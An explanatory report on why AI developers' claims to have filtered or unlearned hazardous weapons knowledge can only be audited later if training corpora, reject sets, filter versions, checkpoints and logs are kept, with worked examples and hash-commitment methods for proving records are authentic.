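# Record retention duties for training data, filter versions and checkpoints of AI models

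## What is a removal claim, and what records does it leave behind?

A retention duty is a legal or contractual obligation to keep a record for a stated time. Banks and drug manufacturers have had such duties for decades, but they are newer for developers of artificial intelligence. They matter most when a developer makes a claim that nobody can check by examining the finished product, such as a claim about hazardous knowledge in a model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from trillions of words of text, and a small part of that text is relevant to making biological or chemical weapons or breaking into computer networks. A removal claim is a developer's statement that it kept such knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data, or removed it afterwards by a procedure called unlearning.

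A model that gives a useless answer to a question about a pathogen may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and have learned to refuse. The difference matters because users find ways around refusals, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer publishes) can train the refusals away. The two cases can look alike from outside. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had the resources to filter their data: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." To settle the matter years later, an investigator needs the artefacts (the data, the filter and the saved copies of the model) rather than documents describing them.

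### A training run and its artefacts

A run starts with a crawl, in which software downloads web pages in bulk. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a crawling period from about March 2013 to May 2026. It also lists text from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), partners' archives and OpenAI's earlier models. This stage produces the raw crawl. Engineers have little reason to keep the original pages once they have extracted the text, but a second crawl cannot replace them because websites change and disappear.

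The next stage is deduplication, in which software finds identical or nearly identical documents and keeps one of each. Developers often delete copies of test questions at the same time, so that the model cannot score well by memorizing them. This stage leaves a smaller dataset and, if someone saves it, a list of what was removed. Both are intermediate files, which the next run of the same code tends to overwrite.

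The filter then scores the remaining documents and drops those that look hazardous. This step leaves a filter version (the exact classifier, word list, threshold and code used) and a reject set (the documents removed). The reject set may never be saved as a file, because the simplest code passes on what it keeps and discards the rest. The classifier can also change without anyone deciding to destroy evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) states that the company used its Moderation API, a content-screening service, and safety classifiers to filter out material including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content, but it gives no version. A customer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Moderation Model Changed*, reproduces a notice that the "latest" moderation model would update automatically the next day, and that anyone who wanted a static version should switch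 to "stable". The notice concerned outside customers, and OpenAI may well have frozen the version it used on its own data. Still, the same name referred to different classifiers at different times, so the name alone does not identify a filter.

After filtering, engineers decide how much of each source to use, so a source can be partly removed and partly kept. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Software then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and packs them into sequences, which form the final training corpus. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a size of 23.8 trillion tokens for one recent open-weight model. A developer can save space by keeping only the recipe for the mix, but the recipe is useless without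 the source data.

During pretraining, the long computation in which the model learns to predict this text, engineers periodically save checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) at one moment, sometimes with the optimizer state needed to resume training. Checkpoints are mainly for recovering from hardware failure, and an old one is no longer needed for this once a newer one exists. Beam's 501.3 billion parameters take up about a terabyte at two bytes each, not counting optimizer state, so deleting all but the last few checkpoints is an obvious way to save storage.

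New data enters after pretraining too. Reflection AI put Beam through two stages of "midtraining" on science, programming and similar material, and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model generated over 100 million attempts at tasks and training reinforced the successful ones. A filter that ran only on the pretraining data does not affect what a model learned in these later stages, which leave their own datasets, logs and checkpoints. Anthropic writes in its system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it takes "snapshots" at various points in training, and that a "helpful-only" version without safeguards also exists. It does not say there how long it keeps any of them.

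The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for the most capable models, recognizes a similar problem with serious incidents, where relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of them.

### Filtering

Developers filter training data because a model cannot memorize a protocol from a document it was not trained on. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built several classifiers to detect CBRN content and chose a small language model trained on labeled examples. They used it to score every document in a pretraining dataset, removed those above a threshold, and trained models from scratch on the rest. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing yields 25%, so filtering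 removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, which is the 33% relative reduction the researchers report. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop.

A developer could truthfully write "we filtered CBRN content with a classifier" about filters that produce different results. On synthetic test documents, a large model prompted with a written definition of harm did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.96, against 0.94 for the small classifier. But when the team added the prompted classifier as a second step on real pretraining data, the hazardous-knowledge score rose slightly instead of falling.

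Developers' claims about released products are often short. For gpt-oss, OpenAI states that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. Checking this would require the version of the GPT-4o filters that OpenAI ran on the gpt-oss data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes data filtering in one sentence, which mentions a "data processing pipeline" used, among other things, to reduce personal information. Anthropic's card for the Claude 5.1 models has a sentence of similar length on "deduplication and classification". Neither sentence is specific enough to count as a removal claim about weapons knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post complained in 2025 that developers who report safety filtering do not describe their methods, the amount they remove or the measured effect,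 and these cards do not provide those details either.

Even a published figure can leave the reject set undefined. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the research paper behind that post, describes a filter with a word list followed by a machine-learning classifier. Documents with no more than two listed terms passed without further review. They made up 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of those for "annealing", a late training stage. The University of Oxford (2025) reported that the team removed "around 8–9% of the dataset", which is roughly the share the word list flagged. If the classifier then cleared some flagged documents, the reject set would be smaller, and the paper allows for pipelines with different numbers of stages. A later reader can identify the removed documents only from the reject set, or from the exact code and its input.

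Filters can also remove less than a whole document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filters that act on individual tokens, using medicine as the test topic. The reject set of such a filter is a collection of fragments, and an investigator would need the surrounding text to understand them.

### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. Researchers first framed it as a way to remove the influence of particular training data without full retraining, according to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026). *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) argued for applying it to hazardous knowledge, on the grounds that a model without that knowledge stays safe even when a user gets past its refusals. It also introduced multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity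 as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Chen and colleagues used these questions, as do most unlearning studies.

The clearest recent removal claims appear in research papers, not in the system cards of commercial products. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, work with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many sub-networks (experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token. The team copied the experts that hazardous text activates more than general text does. It then continued training, letting hazardous text update only the copies and general text only the originals, so that hazardous knowledge collected in the copies and faded elsewhere. Finally, it deleted the copies and used a small amount of conventional unlearning on the hazardous knowledge that remained.

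In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copied experts lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions by 48.4 points, while a general-knowledge score changed by less than 3. Jin and colleagues also tested whether removal lasts through ordinary further training on 250 million tokens. With the best conventional method, accuracy rebounded from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. With their own method, it rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. An unlearning claim can therefore be true at release and false after a customer tunes the model, so a record of the claim has to identify the checkpoint it refers to.

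### What the investigator can compare

The pre-removal checkpoint is the last saved copy of the model before unlearning, and an investigator who holds it can put the same questions to the model from before and after the removal. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, distinguish an evaluator who sees only the released model's outputs from an authorized auditor who holds both checkpoints and can measure the change on each record. They also want a reference model, which they make by repeating the original tuning from the same starting checkpoint without the disputed data. Without this model, an auditor may mistake general damage for successful removal. Their setting is narrow, since they know exactly which records went into a small tuning run. The same check on a commercial model would require that the starting checkpoint, the tuning data and the procedure had all been preserved.

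Jin and colleagues' method shows that "before removal" may need a more precise definition. Their process produces an original model, a full model with the hazardous experts attached, a cut-down version, a recombined version for further tuning, and the public model. The pre-removal checkpoint is the full model just before the last deletion, but an investigator who wanted to know what the relocation itself had done would also need the original. The developer has a reason to keep the full model because it intends to offer it to authorized researchers. Conventional unlearning overwrites the weights in place and gives the developer no such reason to keep the earlier version.

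If a developer filtered a model's training data from the start, there is no earlier version that knew more, so the comparison has to come from somewhere else. The reject set is the easiest source to use, since experts can read samples of it, but it shows only what the filter caught, not the effect on the model. The developer can estimate that effect with modest compute by training a small proxy model with and without the rejected documents. The estimate may not carry over to the full-size model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that filtering worked better on larger models, so a small proxy could understate the benefit.

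The best comparison is an unfiltered twin, a model trained the same way on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues trained their models in such pairs, and drew replacements from a larger pool so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. EleutherAI's collaboration published its twin as *deep ignorance unfiltered*, one of 18 models with 6.9 billion parameters each; the other 17 had filtered data or other safety measures. Training a twin roughly doubles the cost of pretraining. A research group can afford that for a model of this size, but few developers would pay it for one on Beam's scale just to have a comparison. Training the twin later requires the unfiltered corpus.

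The lack of such materials already affects outside researchers. Aravind Krishnan, who studies unlearning at Saarland University, says in Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025) that work like his is "infeasible or irrelevant" without access to models like Olmo, which Ai2 released openly.

### Describing, keeping and demanding access

The law can reach these materials in three ways. One is a duty to describe, which obliges a developer to write down what it did. For example, OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra, which follows a European Union template, mentions "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering" but doesn't give a filter version or the amount removed. A longer, confidential description could contain both, but it would still be the developer's own account. Descriptions also change, so a regulator needs to know which version it is reading. Meta's *Public Summary of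 Training Content* (2026) for its model Muse Spark was in its second version three months after the model reached the EU market.

A duty to keep requires the developer to preserve the artefact itself for a stated period. It is the rarest of the three duties for AI models. The wording largely determines what the developer must keep, because "records of data filtering" could mean a policy document, a spreadsheet of totals or the reject set.

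An access power entitles an authority to demand documents, data or a model, but the authority gets nothing if the item no longer exists. Suppose a regulator with a broad access power asks in 2030 for the filter behind a 2026 model, and the developer replies that it replaced the filter in 2027 and kept no copy. Unless another rule required it to keep one, the developer has complied. A court or regulator can issue a preservation order, which requires a party to stop deleting specified material, but the order cannot recover material already deleted. Conversely, a developer may preserve everything under a contract or an internal policy while no outsider has the right to see it.

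### Three questions about the same claim

To check whether a developer ran the procedure it described, an investigator needs the filter version, the logs and the data. If the developer says it removed every document scoring above 0.939, rerunning the same classifier on the training corpus should find none above that score.

Experts in biology or chemistry would judge whether the procedure caught what it should. They would read samples of the reject set for harmless documents that the filter removed by mistake, and samples of the corpus for hazardous ones that it missed. Chen and colleagues checked for false alarms by reviewing flagged documents by hand, and found them correctly flagged. Finding the misses requires searching the far larger body of text that the filter let through, so if a developer keeps only its reject set, reviewers can check for false alarms but not for misses.

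A model may still have the capability even when the other two questions have good answers. Meta lists filtering of training data among the protections built into Muse Spark. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model scores 88.4% on the WMDP biology questions, and the company judged that without safeguards it would meet the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats. The report's section on mitigations for those threats gives refusal rates but does not describe a data filter. The score could mean that Meta aimed its filter at other material, that the filter missed a good deal, or that the model worked out the answers from ordinary biology. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* raises the possibility that a capable model could re-derive what a filter withheld, and calls this an open research question. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering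 in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of biology models whose developers filtered the data, and that common techniques can recover it.

A low score would be just as hard to interpret without the artefacts. The filter may have worked, the training mix may have contained little biology, or the model may be weak at biology in general. The most direct way to tell these apart is to compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data.

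## What can an auditor check only if the records still exist?

An auditor who examines a removal claim years after release may have only the released model. That would be enough for some audits. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, compares what an auditor can learn from a system's training data, training procedure, untrained architecture and finished model. It describes the finished model as the most useful because an auditor can test its behavior directly, whereas the same training data could produce either a discriminatory hiring tool or a fair one. It also acknowledges that testing the finished model ignores how the developer built the system, which is a large part of a removal claim. The released model can help show whether hazardous knowledge is still present, but it reveals little about whether the developer ran the procedure it claimed to use or whether that procedure caught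 the right text.

### The released model

Tests of a released model are better at proving that knowledge is present than at proving that it is absent, because a wrong answer may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to ask. *Deep Ignorance* therefore treats the results of its own attacks as a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

Benchmark scores can also overstate what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%. In another test, three language models received the answer options without the questions, and all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. A correct answer to one of the other 868 is better evidence of knowledge.

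A model can also work out an answer from related material. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examined a model trained without a set of records and found that a considerable portion of its answers still contained the missing information. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a record was in the training data. To know how many correct answers to expect without the record, an auditor needs a model trained without it.

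For example, the developers of the biology model Evo 2 excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a simple predictor of virulence worked 77% better when it used Evo 2's internal activations than when it used those of a general language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This suggests that Evo 2 acquired harmful knowledge despite the filtering, but a comparison with a different kind of model can't show how much the filtering removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering.

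Even with full access to a model's final weights, an auditor can't prove from them alone which records the developer used. According to *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), training on two datasets with no records in common can produce parameters so similar that a computer stores them as the same numbers. The paper concludes that a developer who claims to have unlearned data must provide auditable evidence that it carried out the unlearning procedure correctly.

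### The training corpus

Rerunning a filter on a preserved corpus is a mechanical check. Finding the hazardous documents the filter missed is harder because they are rare and the corpus is huge.

Suppose experts read a random sample of 100,000 documents from a corpus of 10 billion and find nothing hazardous. If a share p of the corpus is hazardous, the probability that a sample of n documents contains no hazardous ones is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. For this sample the bound is 0.003%, or about 300,000 documents in the whole corpus. The experts therefore can't rule out a quantity of hazardous text about twelve times the size of the collection of 24,453 hazard-related biology papers from which *Deep Ignorance* built its filter.

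To lower the bound to 1,000 documents with a larger random sample, the experts would have to read 30 million documents. At a minute each, that would take 500,000 hours. They would also have to recognize every hazardous document they read.

A targeted search works better. The auditor could rank the whole corpus with a classifier or a list of search terms and draw the sample of 100,000 from the 10 million most suspicious documents. If the experts again found nothing, the upper bound on hazardous documents in that group would be about 300. The other 9.99 billion documents would still need their own sample, but a good search tool would leave few hazardous documents among them.

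If a developer saves only a random sample of 100,000 documents and deletes the rest, a clean sample can never support a better bound than 300,000. If the developer saves the whole corpus, a later auditor can search it again with a better classifier or for a hazard that nobody recognized at the time.

The corpus can also help explain a model's test score by showing whether the training data included the test questions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked for such overlaps in the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a 156-billion-token collection of web text used to train the language model T5. Across several test sets for text generation, between 1.87% and 24.88% of the expected answers appeared in the corpus word for word, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. An auditor could search a preserved corpus for the WMDP questions in the same way.

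### The reject set

The same study is an early example of researchers learning from text that a filter removed. C4's creators built the corpus by filtering the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. One filter dropped every page containing a word on a published list of "bad" words, which they said was meant to remove offensive language. They also published scripts for recreating the corpus, but running these cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues produced and hosted one version with all the filters applied and another without the word list. The pages found only in the second version are the reject set for that filter.

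The word list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%. Those documents contained 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer pages are more likely to include a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

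The filter removed harmless text unevenly. According to a program that classifies English dialects, it removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. The filter's word list helps explain this, since it was written to keep certain words out of a search engine's suggestions and included words such as "sex". Nobody could have learned these removal rates from the statement that the filter targeted offensive language.

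A filter for hazardous biology can make the same kind of mistake. The *Deep Ignorance* word list has 6,178 terms, and a published sample of 100 includes "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", which both occur in ordinary medical writing. In the team's tests, only 44% to 58% of the documents the list flagged were about the targeted topics. The team did not release the filtered-out text, as a precaution. An outside researcher who wanted to study that text as Dodge and colleagues studied C4 would have to rebuild it from web data with the team's code. This is possible because the data and code are public, which they generally aren't for a commercial model.

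### The filter version

An auditor with the exact filter can run it on any document, even if the corpus no longer exists. This shows what kinds of text the filter catches, though not how much of each kind the corpus contained.

A filter's threshold can substantially change what a model is trained on. *Deep Ignorance* describes two training runs that used the same classifier to filter documents for the late "annealing" stage. One run removed documents that scored above 0.0105, or 4.96% of the total. The other used a threshold of 0.5 and removed 2.02%. The annealing data held 89 million documents, so the two settings differ by about 2.6 million. A record that names the classifier but omits the threshold doesn't show which of these documents the model learned from.

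The classifier's accuracy matters as well. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests this by flipping some of its best classifier's labels and training models on the resulting data. When the error rate was low to begin with, even a small increase made filtering significantly less effective. An auditor who substituted a similar classifier could therefore misjudge the original.

A developer may say that its filtered data contains no hazardous documents. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that a training set with 0% unsafe images has 0% only according to the program that labeled it. Models trained on such a set still produced some unsafe images. To check whether the filter had missed unsafe images, the researchers rebuilt the set under stricter and different definitions of "safe" and retrained from scratch. The new models still produced unsafe images,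 which suggests that missed images were not the main cause. The researchers could test this only because they still had the images and the labeling program.

The most important property of a safety filter is its recall, the share of hazardous documents that it catches. If the reject set contains T truly hazardous documents and the filter's recall is r, the filter missed T × (1 − r)/r. Suppose experts estimate from a sample that a reject set contains a million hazardous documents. The filter would have missed about 20,000 others at 98% recall, 111,000 at 90%, and 429,000 at 70%. An auditor can't tell from the reject set alone which is true, because it is the same in all three cases.

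*Deep Ignorance* reports a recall of about 98% for its word list. However, most of the hazardous test documents were scientific papers or machine-written variations on them, and the list's terms came from papers in the same collection. The test also included some ordinary web pages, but only ones the list had already flagged, so they couldn't reveal pages it had missed. The list's recall on forum posts or lecture notes could be lower.

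An auditor with the corpus and the reject set could estimate the filter's recall by searching both with an independent method. If the search found 500 hazardous documents and 450 of them were in the reject set, the estimated recall would be 90%. This estimate would be too high if the filter and the independent method tended to miss the same documents.

### The unfiltered twin

*Deep Ignorance* compares filtered models with an unfiltered twin, which directly shows how filtering changed the model, as none of these records does. On the 868 more reliable questions, the twin scored 42.97% and the model with the strictest filter scored 35.37%. An auditor who saw only the filtered model's score, 10 points above chance, might conclude that the filter had failed. But the twin was 18 points above chance, so filtering had removed about 42% of the advantage over guessing.

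The researchers also used a version of the test in which the model rates each possible answer separately. The twin scored 36.34% on this version and the filtered model 24.44%, which is about chance. How much knowledge seems to remain depends on the format, and the researchers suspect that models can exploit patterns in multiple-choice questions. Average scores on general benchmarks barely changed, from 56.05% to 55.53%. A milder filter produced a multiple-choice score of 33.99%, slightly lower than the strict filter's, so a difference of a point or two between filters probably doesn't mean much.

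The team also used the twin to help rule out another explanation. A biology filter might remove exam questions along with hazardous text, and the model might then do badly because it had little practice with multiple choice. To check, the team trained the twin and a filtered model further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points, and the gap between them remained.

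An auditor can learn more from a series of unfiltered models than from just one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* trains models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on data with the medical text filtered out, and compares them with unfiltered models of several sizes. For each filtered model, it estimates how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, filtering individual tokens had the same effect as cutting training computation by a factor of more than 7,000, while filtering whole documents was equivalent to a factor of about 30. With only one unfiltered model, the researchers could have reported a difference in scores but not these factors.

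Unfiltered models are also the benchmark for how long a removal lasts. In the same study, the researchers measured how much further training on medical text a model needed to match the unfiltered one. At the largest size, a model that had undergone unlearning needed one-thirteenth as much of this training as a model trained with the strongest token filter.

Some methods confine hazardous knowledge to removable parameters, as Jin and colleagues did with copied experts. One training run then produces both the full model and a version without those parameters, so the developer doesn't need to train a separate twin. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* counts this as an advantage over filtering. An auditor could use the full version for comparison, if the developer kept it.

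### The pre-removal checkpoint

Gulati and Wunder show how much an auditor can measure with the pre-removal checkpoint and how easily a simpler test misleads. They used all four combinations of two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two text collections, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (books). For each combination, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 records and made a reference model by retraining without 200 of them. They ran everything with three random seeds.

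Evaluators often test unlearning with membership inference, which uses a model's loss (its prediction error on a text) to infer whether the text was in the training data. They compare the model's loss on the deleted records with its loss on records the developer never used, and summarize the result as an AUC, a number between 0 and 1. An AUC of 0.5 means the test distinguishes the two groups no better than chance, which evaluators usually take as a sign of forgetting.

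Gulati and Wunder first tried the test on the retrained models. They accept a test only if it gives a retrained model an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55, a requirement they call the reference gate. On the abstracts, Llama scored 0.474 and Qwen 0.473, so the test passed. On the books, the models scored 0.122 and 0.257, so the test would have rejected a perfect deletion.

The likely reason is that the deleted books and the comparison books came from different populations, and the test partly detected that difference. When the researchers replaced the comparison group with unused records from the same pool as the deleted ones, Qwen's score moved from 0.257 to 0.523. They ran this check only for that one combination, and after seeing the failure, so it does not show that BookMIA is always misleading. Still, the result shows that an auditor needs a suitable comparison group, so in practice the developer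 must keep some similar records that it never trained on.

A score near 0.5 can also come from a badly damaged model. In one series of experiments on the abstracts, the researchers applied an unlearning method at seven strengths, and four of them gave an average AUC in the acceptable range. At all four, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, had risen at least twelvefold on the text it was supposed to remember.

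To separate forgetting from damage, Gulati and Wunder define a targeted shift fraction (TSF). With L(model, P) as the model's average loss on a set of records P, it is:

TSF(P) = [L(unlearned, P) − L(fine-tuned, P)] ÷ [L(retrained, deleted) − L(fine-tuned, deleted)]

Here "fine-tuned" means the pre-removal checkpoint. The numerator is the change that unlearning caused, and the denominator is the change that real deletion causes. Suppose that on the deleted records the fine-tuned model has a loss of 2.0, the retrained model 2.5 and the unlearned model 2.3. The TSF is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, so unlearning produced 60% of the change that real deletion causes. To pass, a model must score at least 0.5 on the deleted records and between −0.2 and 0.2 on the retained ones. If the unlearned model's loss on the retained records rose from 2.0 to 2.2, their TSF would be 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and the model would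 fail.

A model also had to pass the membership test, and its perplexity could rise by no more than 10% on either the retained records or a separate test set. The researchers tried three families of unlearning methods on Llama with the abstracts, the only combination where they tested unlearning and the membership test was valid. Retraining met every condition with all three seeds, but no setting of any unlearning method did. With one method, weaker settings changed the model too little and stronger ones damaged it.

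If the developer deletes the earlier materials, an auditor can no longer compute most of these quantities. The TSF requires the pre-removal checkpoint for both the numerator and the denominator. The denominator also requires the deleted records, even when the auditor only wants to measure damage to the retained ones. The perplexity comparison requires the pre-removal checkpoint but not the deleted records. The membership test doesn't require that checkpoint, but it does require the deleted records, the original base model and the comparison group. The reference gate requires everything needed to retrain the model. An auditor who has only the released model and some unrelated text can't compute any of these quantities.

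The developer's choice of which checkpoint to keep also matters. When Gulati and Wunder gave a model a routine update on 200 new records and deleted nothing, the TSF on the records marked for deletion still rose to 0.132 for the abstracts and 0.063 for the books. An auditor who compared the released model with a checkpoint from several updates earlier could mistake the effect of routine updates for partial forgetting.

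The researchers also tested whether an auditor could pick out individual deleted records. One detector measures how much the loss on each record changed between the two checkpoints. In all four combinations, it was one of the two best detectors, both of which had an AUC above 0.99 and need the earlier checkpoint. A detector that used only the released model did worse. When deletions are rare, though, many flagged records are false alarms. With one deleted record for every 100 others, the researchers project that only 37% to 79% of the records flagged by the two best detectors would be deleted ones. Holding both checkpoints also carries a privacy risk, because the detectors could expose people who had asked for deletion.

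All of these results come from fine-tuning small models with a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, not from pretraining. Gulati and Wunder say their results may not carry over to larger models. They also tested whether particular records had left a trace, not whether a hazardous ability was gone.

*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P., 2026) also depends on having both checkpoints, the original model and the unlearned one. The paper is about whether a provider can show a user that it really removed the user's data. Its measure, called auditability, starts from the gap between the log-probabilities that the two models give to the same answer. If unlearning worked selectively, the gap is large for deleted data and small for the rest. None of the eleven unlearning methods tested met all four of the paper's criteria, which were auditability, forgetting,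 preserved ability and resistance to outsiders who try to detect the deletion.

Tiwary and colleagues then propose improving the results, partly by training the model directly to widen the gap. A developer could produce a large gap this way, so an auditor should not treat the gap alone as proof of removal. The researchers' full system also still generates answers with the original model and rejects those that the audit measure flags. That may satisfy a user's deletion request, but it would not support a claim that a developer had removed hazardous knowledge from an open-weight model.

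In experiments on image classifiers, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) found that checks based only on a model's outputs can be misleading, and that comparing the internal representations of the original and unlearned models is more reliable (*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*).

### Logs

Without a log, an auditor may not know whether the developer ran a particular filter on a particular corpus before training a model, even if the filter and the corpus both survive. A useful log would give the time of each run, the code version, the settings, and the number of documents that went in and came out. An auditor can check some of these figures with simple arithmetic. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its strict filter removed 8.42% of the 409,935,485 documents in its pretraining data, so the log of that run should show about 34.5 million removals. Large filtering jobs also leave traces in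 a computing cluster's records. The full filtering run for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors. These traces show only that a job of the right size took place, and all of these checks assume that nobody altered the logs.

Auditors also need the logs to rebuild a reference model or judge an existing one. Gulati and Wunder's logs show that fine-tuning took 186 training steps and retraining took 150, because the retrained model had fewer records to learn from. Part of the difference between the two models could therefore come from the shorter training, as Gulati and Wunder acknowledge. *Deep Ignorance* avoided this problem by training its filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens. Without the logs, an auditor could not tell whether the models being compared had received equal amounts of training.

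The table shows what each record can contribute to the three questions about a removal claim.

| Record | Did the developer run the procedure it described? | Did the procedure catch the right text? | Does the model still have the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model alone | No evidence | Little evidence | Can show that knowledge is present, but not that it is absent |
| Training corpus | Yes, together with the filter version | Reveals hazardous documents that the filter missed, through targeted search | Indirect: shows whether test questions were in the data |
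| Reject set | Partly: shows which documents were removed | Reveals harmless documents removed by mistake, but not misses | Only by training small models with and without it |
| Filter version | Yes, together with the corpus | Partly: an auditor can try it on known examples; measuring recall on the real data also takes the corpus | No evidence |
| Unfiltered twin | No evidence | Indirect: shows the filter's overall effect | Yes: measures how much filtering reduced it |
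| Pre-removal checkpoint | Partly: shows that the model changed | With the deleted records, shows whether unlearning hit its target | Yes: allows the same tests before and after removal |
| Logs | Yes, if they are authentic and complete | No evidence beyond the number of documents removed | No direct evidence, but an auditor needs them to rebuild a reference model |

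## How can an auditor tell that the kept records are the real ones?

Suppose a developer filters its training data at the looser *Deep Ignorance* threshold, 0.5, but claims to have used the strict one, 0.0105. When an auditor asks for the corpus years later, the developer applies the strict filter to its old data and submits the result. The auditor reruns the filter, finds no documents scoring above 0.0105 and confirms the claim, although the model learned from documents that the auditor never saw. An honest developer could cause the same error by copying the wrong one of several similarly named datasets.

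*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) studies the general problem of a developer who trains a model on one dataset and tries to convince an auditor that it used another. To rule this out, the auditor has to establish that nobody has changed the records since training and that the records belong to the model in question. Hash commitments are enough to detect changes, but tying the records to the model is much harder.

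### Hash commitments

A hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer makes a hash commitment by publishing a file's hash, or depositing it with an outside body, while keeping the file private. Anyone who later receives the file can compute its hash and compare it with the earlier one.

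A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one document without having the whole corpus, which a single hash of the corpus would require. For a corpus of eight documents, D1 to D8, the developer hashes each document to get h1 to h8. It then joins neighboring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get h12, h34, h56 and h78. Repeating this gives h1234 and h5678, and hashing those two together gives the root, the only value the developer publishes.

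Suppose an auditor wants to check that D3 was in the corpus. The developer supplies D3 and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then computes:

1. h3, from D3
2. h34, from h3 and h4
3. h1234, from h12 and h34
4. the root, from h1234 and h5678

If the result matches the published root, D3 was the third document in the committed corpus. If the developer had changed even a comma in D3, h3 and every value above it would be different. The three supplied hashes are an inclusion proof. A proof needs only one more hash each time the corpus doubles in size, so a proof for one of the 409,935,485 pretraining documents in *Deep Ignorance* would take 29 hashes, less than a kilobyte.

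The same technique works for other records. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes schemes in which the developer merges the data specifying a training run into a hash tree and signs the root. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes that a developer publish one hash before training starts. The hash would cover the training specification, the root of the dataset's hash tree, the initial weights and a list of claims about the run, which can include the hash of a data filter. Including the filter's hash would fix the filter version before the developer knew what an auditor might ask.

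If a developer deposited a root on March 1, 2026 and produces a matching corpus in 2030, then that exact corpus existed by March 1, 2026. Someone other than the developer has to supply the date. Financial firms have long used write-once storage, which prevents overwriting, for a similar purpose.

A developer that makes a dated commitment could still have trained on other text that it never put in the tree, or not have used the committed corpus at all. It could also commit to several corpora and later produce the most flattering one, unless a rule allowed only one commitment for each released model. And no one can recover a file from its hash, so if the developer deletes the corpus in 2027, the commitment will still be valid in 2030 but there will be nothing to compare it with. A law that required developers to deposit hashes would therefore need a separate duty to keep the files.

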